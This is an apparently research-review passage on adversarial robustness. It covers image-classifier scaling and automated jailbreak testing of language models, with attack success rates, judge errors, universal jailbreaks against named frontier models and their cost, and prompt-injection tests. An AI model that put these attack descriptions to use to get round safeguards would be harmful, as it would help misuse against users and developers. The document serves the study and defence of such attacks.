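The sampling method is also a problem because a fragile network needs only a tiny change to its input to become confident. Its samples therefore stay close to the random noise they started from, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. The high measured dimension could be a result of fragility rather than its cause. A better test would train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds without adversarial training and check whether they became robust.

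### Robust classifiers and human categories

If robust training made classifiers see as people do, they should also agree with people about unusual images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using two convolutional networks and two transformers, all robust ImageNet classifiers.

They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". An evolutionary search adjusted the generator's inputs to make both classifiers as confident as possible in their different answers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

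Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

The four classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50%, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, a person agrees with exactly one of them. But in the researchers' simulations, a single classifier with human-like categories agreed with people about 86 to 88% of the time, and none of the four came close to that.

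Better evidence of a general mismatch comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree detectably more often with participants.

These pictures lie well outside the small neighbourhoods that adversarial training covers, so the classifiers didn't fail at what their developers trained them to do. But the results do count against the hope raised by Tsipras and colleagues' finding that robust networks' internal features match human perception better. That improvement seems real but partial, and further gains on RobustBench may not extend it.

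### Hard limits and wasteful methods

The clearest limit on robust accuracy comes from the benchmark. A classifier that judged images exactly as people do would still lose some accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, and only changing which perturbations the benchmark permits could recover it.

The trade-off theory sets the strictest limit, since neither more data nor more computing power removes it. But the proof concerns an artificial problem, and nobody knows how strong the trade-off is in photographs. The fragile-features theory implies a similar loss of clean accuracy if the fragile patterns contain information that the robust ones lack. It doesn't imply that robust accuracy has to stop near 75%, and the human estimate suggests that CIFAR-10 images contain enough robust information for classifiers to go well beyond that.

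The data theory sets a limit only for a given number of training images. Even with that number fixed, methods in 2021 must have failed to use some useful information in the original training set, because synthetic images later raised the record without any extra real photographs.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition would make a trade-off unavoidable, because a network that stops overlapping its features can store fewer of them. This limit applies to a network of a given size, and a larger one could in principle store the same features with less overlap. Exponential misalignment implies no fixed limit, since Salvatore and colleagues think better training could reduce the dimension of a perceptual manifold.

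## Automated jailbreak tests of language models

A language model's answer to a forbidden request has no correct label, so a judge, usually another language model, has to classify it as harmful or harmless. Many disagreements about jailbreak resistance start with this classification. Image benchmarks don't need a judge because people have already labelled the pictures, and a computer can compare those labels with the classifier's.

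### How the tests work

An automated test needs a set of forbidden requests, a family of attacks that rewrite them, and a judge that scores the answers. It should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, established this format. HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours, 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, according to Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026). HarmBench's developers also trained and released a judge so that different teams could score answers the same way. JailbreakBench added a reproducible scoring process and a leaderboard meant to stay up to date, as *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) notes.

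No single benchmark has replaced the earlier ones. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, still uses 200 HarmBench requests, but also measures the resources attacks need and how well they transfer between models. Other teams have written their own requests. The closest thing to a new leaderboard comes from the research organisation FAR.AI, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes its first results.

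Several of the 2026 studies do little to measure over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. FAR.AI's scores count jailbreaks and their cost, so a model wouldn't lose points for refusing ordinary chemistry questions. Niloy and Rahaman tested three defences on ten harmless prompts each, but didn't check over-refusal for the defence that worked best. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed jailbreaks of AI agents, measured over-refusal on two small models and found that defences can increase it substantially.

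### Errors by automated judges

The simplest judges only look for refusal phrases. Niloy and Rahaman used one in a November 2026 comparison of seven open-weight models, all small and fairly old, with 250 prompts per model. It gave Llama-3-8B an attack success rate of 16.8% and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, a rate of 40.8%. But the judge's phrases used only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones and counted them as successful attacks. At least 49 of the 102 successes it counted against Llama-3.1-8B were such refusals. With a language model as the judge, the two rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

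The second judge labelled some answers as partly harmful, and Niloy and Rahaman counted those as successes. By that rule, obfuscated requests (such as encoded or misspelled ones) succeeded 62.3% of the time, more often than any other attack family, but only 7.1% of the answers were fully harmful. The researchers haven't yet validated this judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

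Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. Mu used the same general-purpose language model for the five judges that need one, so that differences between them would come from their methods. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second.

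JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, matched human labels on 85.5% of the second set. Labelling every answer a failed jailbreak would have scored 78%, because people had labelled only 73 of the 330 answers as successful. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge flagged about 85 answers, 30 of them false alarms, and missed about 18 real jailbreaks.

Judges can also be too strict. Timm and colleagues counted a success only if three automated scores all passed a threshold. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, this method counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. FAR.AI's counts are therefore probably too low.

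### Tests of frontier models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, which ranged from insults to malware. The models were Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. In three of the four attack families, another language model wrote the attacks:

- Tree search tries several rewordings of a request, keeps the most promising and builds on them.
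- Iterative refinement revises a prompt after each refusal.
- Persuasion rewrites the request once, for example with an appeal to authority, without seeing the target's response.

The fourth family, static obfuscation, applies fixed changes such as encodings and role-play templates. A fast judge flagged possible successes, and Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five models from different developers judged the answer harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

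| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The judging rule affects the ranking. If one vote out of five is enough, the combined rates are 10.39% for Opus 4.8, 4.45% for Fable 5 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1, which makes Opus 4.8 the least robust. If all five judges must agree, the rates fall to 1.37%, 0.82% and 4.11%, which makes Fable 5.1 the least robust. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule.

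Fable 5 also returned nothing for 44% of the attempts. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against tree search comes from declining to engage. But developers want models to decline harmful requests, so it seems fair to count this as robustness unless the model also declines harmless requests, which Franco didn't test.

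The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally in every attack family, but the gap between the two models was far larger for persuasion than for tree search. However, an attacker's writing ability may matter most for persuasion, which gets only one try. Repeating the test with the same attacker on both models would settle the question.

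Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, then tried them on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. In July 2026, 63 of the random attacks were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

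This fits Franco's 620 confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5. Almost all of them came from attacks that a language model wrote, and each attack had to work on only one request, often about something much less dangerous than a weapon.

Static obfuscation therefore barely works on the best-defended models, but it takes little effort and is still effective against some other frontier models. Adaptive search still works on all three models Franco tested. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025 and found that conversations leading up to a harmful request over several turns were also effective. One such attack succeeded on 53% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini and 35.5% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

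Newer models did not always resist attacks better in those experiments. The average success rate across all 13 attacks was 59.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and 16.8% for o1-mini, but 61.8% for Qwen3-235B, from 2025. Training on the benchmark explains only part of the improvement. When Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench, average success rates fell by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and 26.1 on new requests, but stayed well above those of the best newer models.

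### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Jailbreak studies mostly report average-case robustness, which is how often a model withstands a typical attack. Worst-case robustness requires a model to withstand every attack that the threat model allows. RobustBench estimates the worst case, because it counts a picture as robust only if all of the benchmark's four attacks fail.

The average and worst-case results can differ widely. The 13 attacks had an average success rate of 16.8% against o1-mini, which suggests that it resists about 83% of attacks. But one of them succeeded on 68.5% of the requests, so o1-mini's robustness by RobustBench's rule is at most 31.5%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the corresponding figures are 77% and at most 20.5%.

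Averages over all requests can also hide weaknesses on particular kinds of request. Franco's combined failure rate for Fable 5.1 was 8.19%, but the rate for requests about psychological manipulation was 45.6%. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 21.9% for requests to develop software exploits, while neither Fable model failed on any of them.

Repeated attempts widen the gap further. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

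1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model withstands 99.9% of jailbreak attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63.2% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000.

This calculation assumes that every request has the same p. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 1% chance on one request in ten and no chance on the others. The average is still 0.1%, but after 10,000 attempts per request the attacker has succeeded on only 10% of them. The correct formula averages over requests after allowing for the repeated attempts:

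success rate after N attempts = average over requests of [ 1 − (1 − p_request)^N ]

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested repeated jailbreak attempts on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of a request. A statistical model of how the chance of success per attempt varies between requests, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted success rates for up to 10,000. Biroli's estimates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply that a typical request needs about 56 attempts for an even chance of success, while a request two standard deviations harder needs about 1,900.

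Biroli chose the noise level to make attacks succeed a few percent of the time, so these numbers don't carry over to frontier models. A company that hosts its own model can also block accounts that send thousands of suspicious prompts.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of refusals and its errors are independent, 10,000 refusals will almost certainly include a false success. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then look completely broken. Researchers therefore need to recheck successes found after many attempts.

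Finding no successes doesn't prove worst-case robustness either. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 and none was universal, but at 95% confidence, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still be. Their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so hundreds of thousands of combinations could be universal.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, can also change how often jailbreaks succeed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attacks fixed and varied only this prompt, using ordinary descriptions of personality traits unrelated to safety. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities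 made the attack more successful. Taking the worst of five settings will often raise the rate somewhat by chance, but not by 56 points. These were older open-weight models, and newer ones may be more stable.

### Whether the answers would help an attacker

An answer that looks harmful may be wrong or useless. StrongREJECT found that many apparent successes in earlier research were empty or incoherent, and other researchers described a "jailbreak tax", a loss of ability caused by the attack itself. For example, a model may have trouble solving a hard problem while decoding a cipher and playing a role.

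Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy five Anthropic models lost under 28 jailbreaks. They put multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, into the jailbreak prompts and checked the answers. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with its maximum amount of reasoning. One reason is that stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't.

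The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that mainly requires recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40%. The tax may therefore still matter for complex projects, but the strongest automated attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance on the multiple-choice questions by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues reasonably advise developers not to count on the tax for safety.

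These experiments show that jailbroken models can still answer difficult questions correctly, but they do not show that the answers would enable someone to cause harm. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Franco's judges rated harmfulness without testing whether any instructions worked. An attack success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model would help an attacker.

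### Why jailbreaks have no RobustBench

RobustBench can use the same four attacks for years because every change to an image must stay within a set limit. Text attacks have no comparable limit. They can add pages of context or run over a long conversation, so no fixed set of attacks comes close to covering the possibilities. Mia and colleagues catalogued 116 distinct jailbreak attacks in a literature search that ended in August 2026. FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them on every request would cost too much.

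A fixed set of jailbreaks would also become easier to resist over time, since developers can train their models against it. Timm and colleagues plan to revise their methods periodically. That should keep the test relevant, but scores from different editions won't be directly comparable. Franco replaced the attacker model between rounds because it was no longer the strongest available.

Test results for closed language models are also hard to compare over time. Researchers can download a RobustBench classifier and attack the same file years later, using its gradients. With a closed language model, they can usually only send prompts and read the answers, and the company can change the model or its filters without notice. Timm and colleagues therefore report the week they tested each model. If a later test gives a different score, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model, its filters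 or the attacks caused the change.

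## Scaling experiments on images and language

Finished models usually differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them rarely shows why one resists attacks better than another. Scaling experiments vary these factors deliberately. For images, more scale clearly improves robustness if the training is adversarial, but each further gain requires a much larger increase in scale than the last. For language models the evidence is mixed, and the attacker's computing power matters as much as the defender's.

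### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues based their 2024 record on more than 200 adversarial training runs. They trained eight versions of one convolutional network design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from one diffusion model, run for five different numbers of steps, and two other generators. The researchers graded each of these seven sources by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. The best source had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.54, where 0 is a perfect match.

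The results fit the formula

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

L is the loss on test images, both unaltered and attacked. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few training images. A and B′ set the size of these terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink. E′ is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited training images.

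The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, so a network ten times larger removes about 42% of the first term. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the pictures:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse pictures therefore raise the loss that can't be removed, and they also make additional pictures less useful. A straight line then converts loss into robust accuracy:

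accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

The record-setting network is a fair test of the formula because it was larger and trained for longer than any run used to fit it. It had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, some of them twice. With an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives an accuracy of about 73.7%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it probably reached about 75% under PGD, only about a point above the prediction. The difference is perhaps because the training set also included some real photographs.

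Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, where N is the size of the network and D is the number of training images. As compute increases, loss is lowest when the network and the number of images grow at roughly the same rate. By this standard, the network that set the 2023 record was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

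According to the formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the loss that scaling can still remove. Starting from 10²¹ operations, slightly fewer than the record run used, the first tenfold increase adds about 2.5 points of robust accuracy and the second about 1.9.

With unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images (an FID of 0), a loss of 0.48 would remain, which corresponds to the predicted accuracy ceiling of 89.8%. No generator in the study achieved an FID of 0. With the best actual source, predicted accuracy levels off at about 84%.

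Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, reaching human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The formula gives an accuracy of about 89% at that point, which is close to the ceiling. They conclude that the field needs more efficient training and better network designs.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

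10³⁰ operations is about 700 million times the compute of the largest run. Small errors in the fit can grow a lot when extrapolated that far, and the study contains some evidence that they do.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the data in three ways. For 10²⁵ operations and one of their better image sources, the three fits predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which the conversion line turns into robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. They describe the results as similar, which is true for how to divide compute between the network and the data, but the predicted accuracies span nine points, more than all the progress on CIFAR-10 between 2021 and 2024.

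The fit with the lowest loss is a power law with no E′ term, so it has no ceiling. At 10²⁵ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the minimum losses of 0.56 and 0.55 in the other two fits. The ceiling is therefore partly an assumption of the formula.

The height of the ceiling is uncertain too. The third fit puts the minimum loss with perfect pictures at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. Reaching 85% would take roughly a thousand times as much compute under the third fit as under the second.

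The conversion from loss to accuracy can't hold everywhere either, because it gives an accuracy above 100% for any loss below about 0.34. The line must bend at some point, but the existing runs don't show where.

The human estimate of about 90% seems to support the predicted ceiling, but it doesn't show that networks will approach human accuracy along this curve.

The formula also describes only one training recipe. After Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse to the record network, its robust accuracy rose by 1.57 points without retraining. By the formula, the same gain from scaling would have taken about four times the compute. If the gain is real, changes in method that need little compute can still improve robustness more than a large increase in scale.

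So the formula is useful for predicting how much robust accuracy this recipe would gain from the next tenfold increase in compute, but unreliable for predicting where robust accuracy will finally stop. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is best taken as evidence that scaling this recipe to human level is hopeless, which would still be true if the estimate were off by a factor of a thousand.

### AdvXL on ImageNet

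The largest published gain from scaling came on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used their method, AdvXL, to train a billion-parameter vision transformer on web images. The model reached 71.0% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, compared with the previous best of 59.6%. Clean accuracy rose from 78.9% to 83.9%.

Ordinary adversarial training at this size would have required too much compute, so they split the training into two stages. In the first, much longer stage, the network trained on shrunken pictures against attacks of only one or two steps. In the second, it trained on full-size pictures against three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller network, halving the height and width of the pictures in the first stage cut compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. They estimate that using full-size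 pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

The web images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion images with captions but no class labels. The network learned to match each attacked image with its caption, using a text model from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It processed 5.12 billion images in the first stage, or about four passes through the collection.

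The table shows how robust accuracy changed with the network, the data and the length of training. Robust accuracy is measured under a 20-step PGD attack, and compute is relative to the first row.

| Network | Pictures added to ImageNet | First-stage samples | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 1× | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 3.4× | 74.8% | 54.7% |
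| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 11× | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 3.4× | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 789 million | 6.8× | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 789 million | 16× | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 18× | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 77× | 83.3% | 68.2% |

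Larger networks help much less without more data. On ImageNet images alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute and gained 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same change gained 2.2 points. More varied images also helped without extra compute. ViT-L gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K while processing the same number of samples. In the two rows with web images, data and training length increased together, so their effects can't be separated.

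Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation in the largest runs. The billion-parameter network's result is about 20 points below the clean accuracy of the best undefended classifier, compared with 29 points for the best leaderboard entry. The robustness also carried over to other kinds of small change. AdvXL trained only against ℓ∞ attacks but kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of length 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained the same way. The ℓ2 test is relatively mild, since changing every pixel value by 4/255, as an ℓ∞ attack can, produces a change about three times as long.

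Wu, Huang and colleagues later trained on synthetic images and reported 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025). If their limit was also 4/255, this is practically equal to AdvXL's score, which comes from 5,000 test images and has a margin of error of more than a point. ImageNet robustness at this limit therefore seems to have jumped in 2024 and barely moved since.

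### Scale without adversarial training

Most large image models have never trained on adversarial images. They have become better at recognising unusual or damaged images, but not at resisting an attacker who uses their gradients.

*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), an early example, tested networks on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers chose because they fool standard classifiers. A network trained on ImageNet labelled 10.2% of them correctly, while the largest of the networks trained on about a billion Instagram pictures labelled 61.0% correctly. The photographs were unaltered, so the result is little evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks.

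Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They altered ImageNet pictures with colour shifts, overlaid shapes, inserted objects, blur and similar damage, and changes of artistic style. They counted an attack as successful if the model labelled the original picture correctly but mislabelled the altered one.

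Ten times more training pictures went with an average attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times more parameters went with a rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data, so these figures overlap. A formula that includes both factors separates them:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(pictures) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

By this estimate, a tenfold increase in data alone gains less than half a point. The estimate is rough because the 36 models also differ in design, training method and how carefully their developers selected the data. Selection seems to matter a lot. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million curated images, and two models trained on about 155 times as many only came close to matching it.

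None of these attacks searched for the weaknesses of a particular model, so the trend may not hold for gradient attacks, and other evidence suggests it doesn't. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, used 200 pictures that earlier researchers had attacked with changes of up to 16/255. The attacks targeted models other than the ones tested, so they had to transfer. The table shows accuracy on the original and attacked pictures.

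| Model | Adversarial training | Original | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None known | 63.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None known | 57.0% | 13.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% | 38.0% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, image encoder only | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 62.0% |

The two largest models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so only the drop within each row is informative. Models with 72 and 90 billion parameters lost 36 to 44 points, while the much smaller Delta2 lost none.

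### Model size in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the most systematic test of size in language models. They tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with the same design and training data, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers that choose between two answers, such as whether or not an email is spam. This task needs no judge, and even tiny models can do it well when they aren't under attack.

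The attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to improve a string of ten tokens over many rounds. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so its ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were similarly uneven.

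The pattern was much more regular with adversarial training. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacks from the pool and ordinary examples. After five rounds, attack success rates on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought them below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more compute in total because each round took more.

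Larger models also generalised better to slightly different attacks. After training with the attack string at the end of the input, large models kept most of their robustness to strings placed 90% of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. But no model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning. This is worrying for jailbreaks, where the attacker can change much more than the position of ten tokens.

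A 2026 comparison of ordinary chat models gives weaker evidence. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict jailbreak resistance among seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more resistant, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success (p = 0.12). With only seven models, though, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the study can't rule out a substantial effect of size.

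Its models also came from five developers with different safety training. Mistral-7B gave at least partly harmful answers to 62.0% of the prompts, compared with 29.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size. Phi-4-14B, the largest of the seven models, judged the answers, including its own. The finding shows that size is a bad way to choose among small open models, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if one developer made the same model ten times larger.

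### The attacker's compute

Most attacks on language models succeed more often with more compute, so a success rate applies only to a given amount of compute. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with the number of attack rounds, both before and after adversarial training. On the spam task, attacks that used one-millionth of the pretraining compute per example broke the Pythia models about half the time. After adversarial training that used one hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, attacks with the same amount of compute succeeded less than 10% of the time.

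They then asked how much more an attacker must spend as the defender spends more. For a given model and a fixed success rate of 2%, the relationship was roughly

attack compute needed = k · (adversarial training compute)^s

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size tested, so by this measure the attacker always has the advantage. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

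But the constant k rose with model size, so larger models took more compute to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing and the trend holds. That seems too uncertain to rely on, because it extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters, tested on two-way choices with short attack strings.

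The comparison of exponents also leaves out how compute adds up over many attacks. A defender trains the model once, while this attacker spends compute on every example, and at the budgets above a single example takes a tenth of the compute used for the whole adversarial training. That favours the defender, but one good jailbreak can work on many requests, and its inventor can share it.

Image attackers seem to get less from extra compute. AutoAttack runs four attacks, yet it usually lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point more than the 40-step PGD attack that Bartoldson and colleagues used. When there is a strict limit on how much an attack can change each colour value, existing attacks already find most of the misclassifications they can.

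### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use more compute each time the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before answering. They only let the models reason for longer and didn't train them against the attacks.

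In one group of tests, the model had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, and the attacker's budget was the length of the passage. Others used a second language model that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. Larger budgets helped the attacker, but for any fixed budget, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Hiding instructions in web pages that the model had to read gave similar results.

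The results were much weaker for realistic misuse. When a second language model rewrote harmful requests, the attack succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues argue that this isn't really a failure of robustness, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request, and the policy then allowed an answer that the automated judge still marked as useful for the original purpose. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies a limit on what reasoning can do, since more thought helps a model apply a clear rule and rules about misuse are often unclear.

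Human attackers had more trouble. Forty red-teamers tried to make o1-preview break its content policies without knowing how much reasoning it was using.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts on average at the highest level as at the lowest (23 versus 11). Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so the differences among the middle levels could easily be chance. The extra attempts would also do little to stop a determined attacker.

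Longer reasoning has its own weaknesses. An attacker can persuade a model to think less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, though a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning. It is a more serious problem if the attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust, but only while the reasoning is hidden. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, probably because a longer text has more places where something harmful can appear. Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, since models may use tools while they reason, and attackers have ways to extract hidden text.

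More reasoning also helps less with images. OpenAI's vision version of o1 mislabelled 46% of the attacked pictures at first and 39% with the most reasoning. McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps mainly when the model can already make sense of attacked input. When they asked models to think step by step about the 200 attacked pictures, Delta2's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 73.0% and the lightly trained FARE model's from 56.0% to 65.5%. The 90-billion-parameter Llama model went from 27.0% to 27.5%, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.0% to 18.0%.

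McDonald and colleagues count only the first two gains as significant, using a strict threshold of 0.01. At the more common 0.05, the Qwen gain and a 6.5-point gain for the untrained LLaVA model would also count. It is safer to conclude that adversarially trained models gained more and that the others may have gained a little.

A test with gradient attacks supports the same conclusion. McDonald and colleagues repeated a defensive instruction in the prompt, as a crude way of using more compute, and counted the PGD steps the attacker needed. With changes of up to 64/255, five repetitions raised the number from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained model. The attack fooled Delta2 about the shape of a football only by making the ball look like a cube.

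### What a tenfold increase bought

The table shows the main results on a common scale. Where a study covered more than a tenfold range, the figure is the average for each tenfold increase.

| Setting | What grew tenfold | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (Bartoldson and colleagues) | Compute, from 10²¹ operations | About 2.5 points more robust accuracy, by the formula |
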